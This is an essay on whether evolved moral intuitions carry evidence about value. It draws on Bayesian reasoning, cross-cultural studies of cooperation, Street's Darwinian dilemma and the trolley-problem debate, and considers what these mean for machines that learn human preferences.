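Intuition can't refute a valid proof, because if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. But anyone who is more certain that the conclusion is false than that the premises are true can reasonably reject a premise. The usual answers to Allais's questions don't refute the theorem that anyone who obeys certain axioms maximises expected utility. They show that many people don't obey all the axioms, so the theorem doesn't describe them.

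A premise that fails to describe how people choose may still describe how they ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes between studying the choices people are disposed to make and studying those they ought to be disposed to make. An engineer who wants to predict choices should drop independence if it predicts badly, but one who wants to help people choose better needs to know whether they accept it, and the experimental results on that are mixed.

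Sometimes nobody has stated the premise in question. The argument against 1A and 2B assumes that money is all that matters about each outcome. It also assumes that people treat a lottery whose prize is another lottery like a single lottery with the same overall chances. Armstrong's theorem about behaviour and preferences conflicts with everyday experience for a similar reason, because people add their own assumptions when they infer each other's preferences. Stating the hidden premise can remove the conflict, and it often suggests a test. If regret explains why a woman chooses 1A, she might choose 1B for a friend who will never hear about the certain million.

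The intuition may also be unreliable. The best sign is that it changes with something people agree is irrelevant, or disappears when they see the relevant facts together, as with the birds. An explanation of where an intuition came from, including an evolutionary one, may give another reason to trust or distrust it, but doesn't by itself show that the intuition is wrong. Savage could explain why he had been drawn to 2B, but Allais could have accepted that explanation and kept his own choice.

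Finally, a person's values may not fit into one consistent ranking. She may believe that adding happy people makes a world no worse, that equality and higher welfare make it better, and that a vast number of dreary lives is worse than a smaller number of wonderful ones. If she still holds all these beliefs after careful thought, a model that assigns one score to each world has to misrepresent at least one of them. A model that keeps the beliefs separate and records which she feels most strongly about will be more accurate. A machine acting for her can often avoid choosing between them, because very few decisions involve populations large enough to make them conflict.

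## Whether evolved moral intuitions carry information about value

Most people feel that they owe something to a neighbour who has helped them. Biologists explain that among animals that meet repeatedly, those that return favours tend to get more help and so leave more descendants. Some people trust the feeling more because of this explanation, since the feeling must have been useful, while others doubt it because it would have spread whether or not anyone really owes anyone anything.

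These people may not disagree, since the feeling could be evidence for different claims: that the person values returning favours, that returning favours helps her group to cooperate, or that returning favours is right whatever anyone thinks. An evolutionary explanation of the feeling has different consequences for each claim.

### When an intuition is evidence

An intuition is evidence for a claim only if people are more likely to have it when the claim is true than when it is false. If $J$ is the intuition and $V$ the claim, then

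$$P(V \mid J) = \frac{P(J \mid V)\,P(V)}{P(J \mid V)\,P(V) + P(J \mid \neg V)\,P(\neg V)}$$

Suppose someone gives a moral claim a probability of 0.5. She thinks people would have the intuition that it is true with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The intuition then raises the probability of the claim to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. If people would have the intuition with probability 0.8 either way, the claim stays at 0.5, however strong the intuition is.

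With invented numbers, the feeling about the neighbour might work out like this:

| Claim | Chance of the feeling if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values returning favours | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Returning favours helps groups cooperate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Returning favours is right, whatever anyone thinks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

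Feeling obliged to return a neighbour's favours is a large part of valuing returning them, so the feeling is strong evidence that a person has this value. It isn't conclusive, because she may only be embarrassed that the neighbour is watching. The feeling is also evidence that returning favours helps people cooperate, because if doing so had not helped our ancestors, fewer people would probably have the feeling today. The numbers for the claim that returning favours is right are the ones a sceptic would choose, and philosophers dispute them.

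Many philosophers also think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, which makes it odd to ask what people would feel if one of them were false. The thousandth digit of pi could not have been otherwise either, but someone who doesn't know it can still treat a calculator's answer as evidence, because she has reason to think that calculators usually get such things right. It is difficult to find a similar reason to trust moral intuitions.

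Agreement among judges adds little evidence when their judgements come from the same source. If ten people inherited a moral intuition from the same ancestors, asking all ten provides little more evidence about whether it is correct than asking one.

### Approval of cooperation in 60 societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of living together. They use game theory to derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. Bravery and deference count as cooperative because rivals who can tell which of them would win don't need to fight. The theory predicts that people everywhere will consider all seven good.

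To test this, the researchers used an archive of anthropologists' writing about 60 societies, chosen to represent the regions of the world. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, and at least one anthropologist had lived there for over a year and knew the language. The researchers searched the archive for passages about morals and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest from 1704. Two of them read all the paragraphs and picked out 1,426 that seemed relevant. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then judged those 1,426 independently, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

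Of the 962 observations of a moral attitude towards one of the seven behaviours, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

The coding rules partly explain this lopsided result. A mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" was enough to count as approval, so an anthropologist's wording could produce a favourable observation. Before their discussions, the readers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For dividing disputed resources, the score was 0.14, mainly because the third reader had counted every kind of sharing. However, none of their disagreements was about whether a society approved or disapproved.

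The evidence also had many gaps. Anthropologists had recorded approval of respecting property in 54 of the societies, but approval of dividing disputed resources in only nine. The average society had evidence on 4.4 of the seven behaviours, so over a third of the combinations of society and behaviour were blank. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven in societies with more paragraphs, and argue that fuller records would fill in many of the blanks. But *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and cooperation in 15 cultures, warns that missing data in such archives are often systematic, and that the sampling and coding can be unrepresentative or out of date. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to search records of 256 societies for words associated with each behaviour. They again found most of the seven in most societies, with small differences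 between regions and ways of making a living.

Even if we accept these results, they give us only one of the two probabilities that the test requires. They suggest that people are very likely to approve of a practice if it is one of these forms of cooperation. We also need to know how often people feel just as strongly about practices that do nothing for cooperation. If people moralise 90 per cent of cooperative practices and 30 per cent of the others, a moral feeling triples the odds that a practice helps cooperation, but if they moralise 80 per cent of the others, the feeling barely changes those odds.

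Several commentators on the study gave reasons to think the second probability is high. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere care about other people's sex lives and treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mentioned the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that both sides want. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review of the field, also says that the theory neglects disgust. Curry and colleagues replied that many of these attitudes may serve cooperation. Rules about corpses, for instance, protect other people from infection. This reply may be right, but it makes it harder to answer Bloom's question about what would count against the theory.

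Smith and Kurzban also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to split the earnings in proportion to work, while the other preferred equal shares. A person's feeling about what is fair can therefore be evidence of which division benefits them.

Based on the study, a program that learns what people value could reasonably start by assuming that a stranger probably approves of loyalty and disapproves of theft. It would mostly need to learn how she weighs such values against each other, which Curry and colleagues could not measure. They had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, noted that such conflicts divide people even within one tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep,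 while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than follow his father.

### Why quick judgements can be good ones

Intuitions can also carry information because of how people form them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that many come from simple rules, such as doing what one's peers do. In *Moral Intuition = Fast and Frugal Heuristics?* (2008), he argues that no such rule is good or bad in itself, because its results depend on the environment. In one of his examples, over 99 per cent of Austrians were registered as willing organ donors in the early 2000s, compared with about 12 per cent of Germans. Austrians were donors unless they opted out, while Germans had to opt in, and most people in both countries kept the default.

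This rule saves effort and works well where sensible people have chosen the defaults. It also affects what an observer can learn from people's choices. An Austrian would probably stay on the register whether or not she cared about donation, so her staying is almost no evidence of her wishes, but a German who signs a donor card almost certainly wants to donate.

In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), the philosopher Peter Railton compares intuition to a skill. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, because years on the ward have trained her feelings. Railton thinks people train their moral feelings in a similar way. He applies this to a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Most people condemn them but struggle to find a reason that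 fits the story. Railton imagines another brother and sister who play Russian roulette once, for fun, and also come to no harm. Nobody thinks their luck makes it irrational to condemn them. So the feeling about the first pair may be good evidence of how sex between siblings usually turns out, even though no harm follows in the story.

The comparison works best where people find out whether they were right. A nurse soon learns whether a patient recovered, but someone who judges a stranger harshly may never learn that she was unfair. More years of judging strangers will then make her more confident without making her more accurate.

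In *Resource-Rational Contractualism* (2024), Sydney Levine and colleagues propose that moral judgement is a way to estimate, with little time and effort, what everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain. Real bargaining takes too long, so people usually apply a standing rule, such as not jumping the queue. When the rule fits badly, they can imagine the bargaining instead. For example, most people would let a customer go to the front of a café queue to ask for a spoon, since the others lose only a few seconds and would want the same favour.

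On this account, one person's intuition contains information about many people's interests, which would be useful to a machine that has to serve all of them. But it covers only the interests of those whose agreement people thought they needed. Slave owners, for example, could judge a rule acceptable to everyone without considering whether enslaved people would accept it.

### Natural selection and what people want

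A more ambitious approach uses evolution to work out what a person's planner is like. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the possibility of treating people's biases as the best behaviour for their ancestors' environment. For example, eating every sweet thing available made sense when sugar was scarce. If we knew what purpose human decision-making served, we might be able to work out how it operates, and then infer from a person's choices what she wants.

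They don't expect this to work, because it seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals, which they say is "certainly not the case". Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but few people aim for that. A program that assumed they did would treat a couple's use of contraception as a mistake and might try to prevent it.

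The reason people have a desire can be quite different from what they desire. Parents love their children because parents who did so left more descendants, but they want their children to be well and happy. Evolution can help explain why this preference is so common, and a common preference is a good first guess about someone we haven't met. But if she tells us that she doesn't want children, the evolutionary explanation gives us no reason to correct her.

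### Street's Darwinian dilemma

None of this shows that an intuition is evidence of what is right independently of people's attitudes. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution makes it hard to believe that intuitions are such evidence. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right whatever anybody thinks about them, even after careful reflection.

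Street's first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. A creature that took danger as a reason to come closer would not leave many offspring. People almost everywhere believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and hardly anyone believes that someone's kindness is a reason to punish them. In her view, people inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than finished moral judgements. Chimpanzees seem to share some of these tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called on to kill other men's infants, and our considered morality would probably look very different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and argues only for what would follow if they are roughly right.

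The realist has to explain how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, our values could match those truths only by luck, so most of them are probably wrong. Street compares this to sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Thinking harder would not help, because people can only assess some of their values in the light of others, and natural selection influenced all of them.

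Alternatively, evolved values may be related to what is truly valuable, because ancestors who could recognise it survived more often. Street calls this the tracking account. She treats it as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a rival, the adaptive link account, is better. On that account, values spread because they linked situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who felt that they should return favours did return them, and so got more help. This explanation is simpler because it works whether or not anyone truly ought to return favours. It also explains why people hold these values in particular, while the tracking account only adds that the values are true.

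If Street is correct, people would be equally likely to feel that they should return favours whether or not doing so is independently right, so the feeling would be no evidence that it is right. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that all three main objections to the tracking account fail.

Some realists hold that being right is the same thing as having some natural property, as water is H₂O. If that property were helping groups to cooperate, moral intuitions would be as good a guide to what is right as they are to what helps groups cooperate. Street replies that these realists must have used their moral judgements to choose the property, so the question of where those judgements came from arises again.

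### Pushing a stranger off a footbridge

Other philosophers and psychologists argue against only some intuitions. When a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, most people think the driver may steer it onto another track, where it will kill one man. Most also think it would be wrong for someone on a footbridge to push a large stranger into the trolley's path, although this too would kill one and save five.

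The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered cases like these. They proposed that refusing to push comes from fast emotional processes, and that accepting one death to prevent five comes from slower reasoning. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer concluded that we should distrust the emotional judgements. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer suggested that for most of human history people could only harm each other at close range, so we evolved a strong reaction against pushing and none against throwing a switch. He argued that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing became possible a million years ago or two hundred years ago.

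This argument is easier to test than Street's because it is about a specific feature that people respond to, physical closeness. If people's judgement changes with closeness, and closeness makes no moral difference, the change is not evidence of a moral difference.

The experiments gave less support than they first seemed to. Berker (2009) notes in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that the first study reported slower answers from people who approved of harm at close range, as if they had to overcome an emotion. But some of its dilemmas described acts that almost everyone quickly rejected, such as a man arranging for someone to rape his wife so that he could comfort her. When Greene and colleagues excluded these cases, the difference in speed disappeared. Five moral philosophers later examined the 19 dilemmas about close-range harm, and most thought only five of the dilemmas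 offered a real choice between avoiding a wrongful act and producing the best result.

Berker's main objection would apply even if the data were perfect. A brain scan can show that a judgement involves emotion, but we need a further argument to show that emotion makes the judgement unreliable. Psychologists can attribute common errors about probability to crude shortcuts because they know the right answers, but we can't say the same of emotion in moral judgement without knowing which judgements are right. Singer's argument is stronger because it relies on the premise that closeness is morally irrelevant, but this premise is itself a moral intuition. Berker concludes that the argument rests entirely on this intuition and that the brain scans add nothing.

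This seems a little too strong. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene replied that a scientific finding and an ordinary moral belief can together support a conclusion that neither supports alone. Suppose researchers discover that jurors' verdicts depend on the defendant's race. Together with the common belief that race shouldn't matter, this finding shows which verdicts to distrust. The researchers could discover this without brain scans, by giving people the same case with only the defendant's race changed.

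Anyone modelling people's preferences must also judge whether closeness ought to matter in order to decide whether the reluctance to push belongs in the reward function or is an error in the planner.

### Arguments that prove too much

Street and Singer both make debunking arguments, in which they argue that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), objects that such arguments are hard to limit to a few chosen beliefs. Singer wants to discredit the intuition about pushing and keep the principle that we should reduce suffering. But natural selection also explains well why people think suffering is bad, so the same argument counts against his principle. In later work, Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek reply that selection cannot easily explain why anyone should care equally about strangers, and that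 this conviction must come from reason. Their reply is a better defense of equal concern than of the belief that pain is bad.

Street intends her argument to apply to all values, so she can accept that result. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common reply, which is that her argument would also apply to reasons for belief. Evolution also shaped people's sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. If this influence shows that reasons for action depend on our attitudes, then reasons for belief should depend on them too, which many philosophers find absurd. Street says in a note to her paper that she thinks the argument does extend to reasons for belief.

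In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), Katia Vavova argues that debunkers cannot show that evolution led us away from the moral truth without some idea of what the moral truth is. If we may use our moral beliefs, we find that evolution gave us many good ones, such as that we should care for our children. We can't tell whether we are wrong without using any of them, just as we couldn't check our eyesight without looking at anything. Ruling out error without relying on the beliefs in question is a very general problem that does not depend on evolution.

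Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, similarly argues that evolution gives realists no new reason to worry, whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they are, he says, evolution led us to a true belief by making us value what we enjoy, without needing to track the truth. If they aren't, many of our values are mistaken, and the realist should accept the sceptical conclusion.

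These replies weaken the claim that evolution shows our values to be false, but they don't give us an independent reason to think our values are true. Someone who uses her own values to judge whether her intuitions are reliable will probably conclude that they are, but that check is as circular as the clickbait programmers' was.

### Part of the answer or a measuring instrument

Street rejects realism about value and holds that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes. On one version of this view, a person has a reason to do something if she would think so in reflective equilibrium. A man who thinks that strangers from another group deserve worse treatment is then mistaken if he would give up the belief after weighing it against his other values. On this view, evolution supplied many of the attitudes he starts with, but their origin doesn't discredit them.

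If values depend on people's attitudes, a machine that learns those values has to learn people's intuitions too. A designer who deletes the reluctance to push someone off a footbridge to save others, because it evolved among people who fought with their hands, removes something people value. To justify that, the designer would need evidence that people would give it up themselves. The designer can also misidentify an intuition, because an answer someone gives on a bad day may not express a lasting attitude.

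If values are independent of us, an intuition is more like a thermometer reading. Engineers can check a thermometer in boiling water, and if it shows 102 degrees, they subtract two from later readings. People have no similar way to check a moral intuition. They can only compare it with other intuitions, which may reveal conflicts but not an error they all share.

Suppose a program finds that people give five times as much weight to a neighbour's suffering as to a foreigner's. Someone who thinks values depend on attitudes would keep the factor of five unless people would reject it on reflection. A realist who thinks distance is irrelevant would want to correct it to one. Even the realist should agree that an accurate model of these people's preferences includes the factor of five. She disagrees only about whether a machine should act on it. Street's dilemma is therefore a weak objection to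 learning what people value, but a much stronger one to the hope that a machine could discover what is right by doing so.

Moral realists and anti-realists may often write the same program in practice. Stuart Armstrong has noticed this in arguments about his own theorem, where both sides accept some assumption about what people want. He says the more anti-realist side chooses to accept the assumption because it agrees with our intuition, while the more realist side thinks it is true for the same reason. He doesn't find it productive to dig further, which is reasonable while everyone's intuitions stay the same. But if advertising or a machine gradually changed them, the realist could say the new intuitions were wrong even if nobody still felt so, and the anti-realist would have to find another basis in people's attitudes for condemning the change.

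### Where the information runs out

The reasons for trusting moral intuitions all depend on familiar conditions. Gigerenzer's simple rules work in environments that suit them, Railton's trained feelings need experience to train them, and the standing rules that Levine and colleagues describe come from problems people have met before. Greene compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings for ordinary pictures and a manual mode for unusual ones. He recommends relying less on automatic reactions to problems people have too little experience with, whether personal, cultural or evolutionary. Slow reasoning, the manual mode, also has limits because it has to start from something the person already values.

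In the Bayesian test, the two probabilities move closer together in unfamiliar situations. Suppose people would have a certain feeling with probability 0.8 if a practice helped a group cooperate, and 0.4 if it didn't. In a society of minds that can copy themselves or rewrite their own desires, both probabilities might be 0.6, and the feeling would then be no evidence about whether the practice helped. The feeling could be just as strong as before, so people might not notice that it had stopped being informative.

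An intuition about a society unlike any that has existed could still show what someone values, since she may have a firm attitude to things that have never happened. But often she will form the attitude only when someone asks. Suppose that half of a group think it would be murder to delete one of two identical copies of a woman when the question calls the copy "she", but only a tenth think so when it calls the copy "the backup". A program given only the first wording would record an even split, and a program given only the second would record a clear majority against calling it murder. Both would have learned more about the wording than about what these people value.
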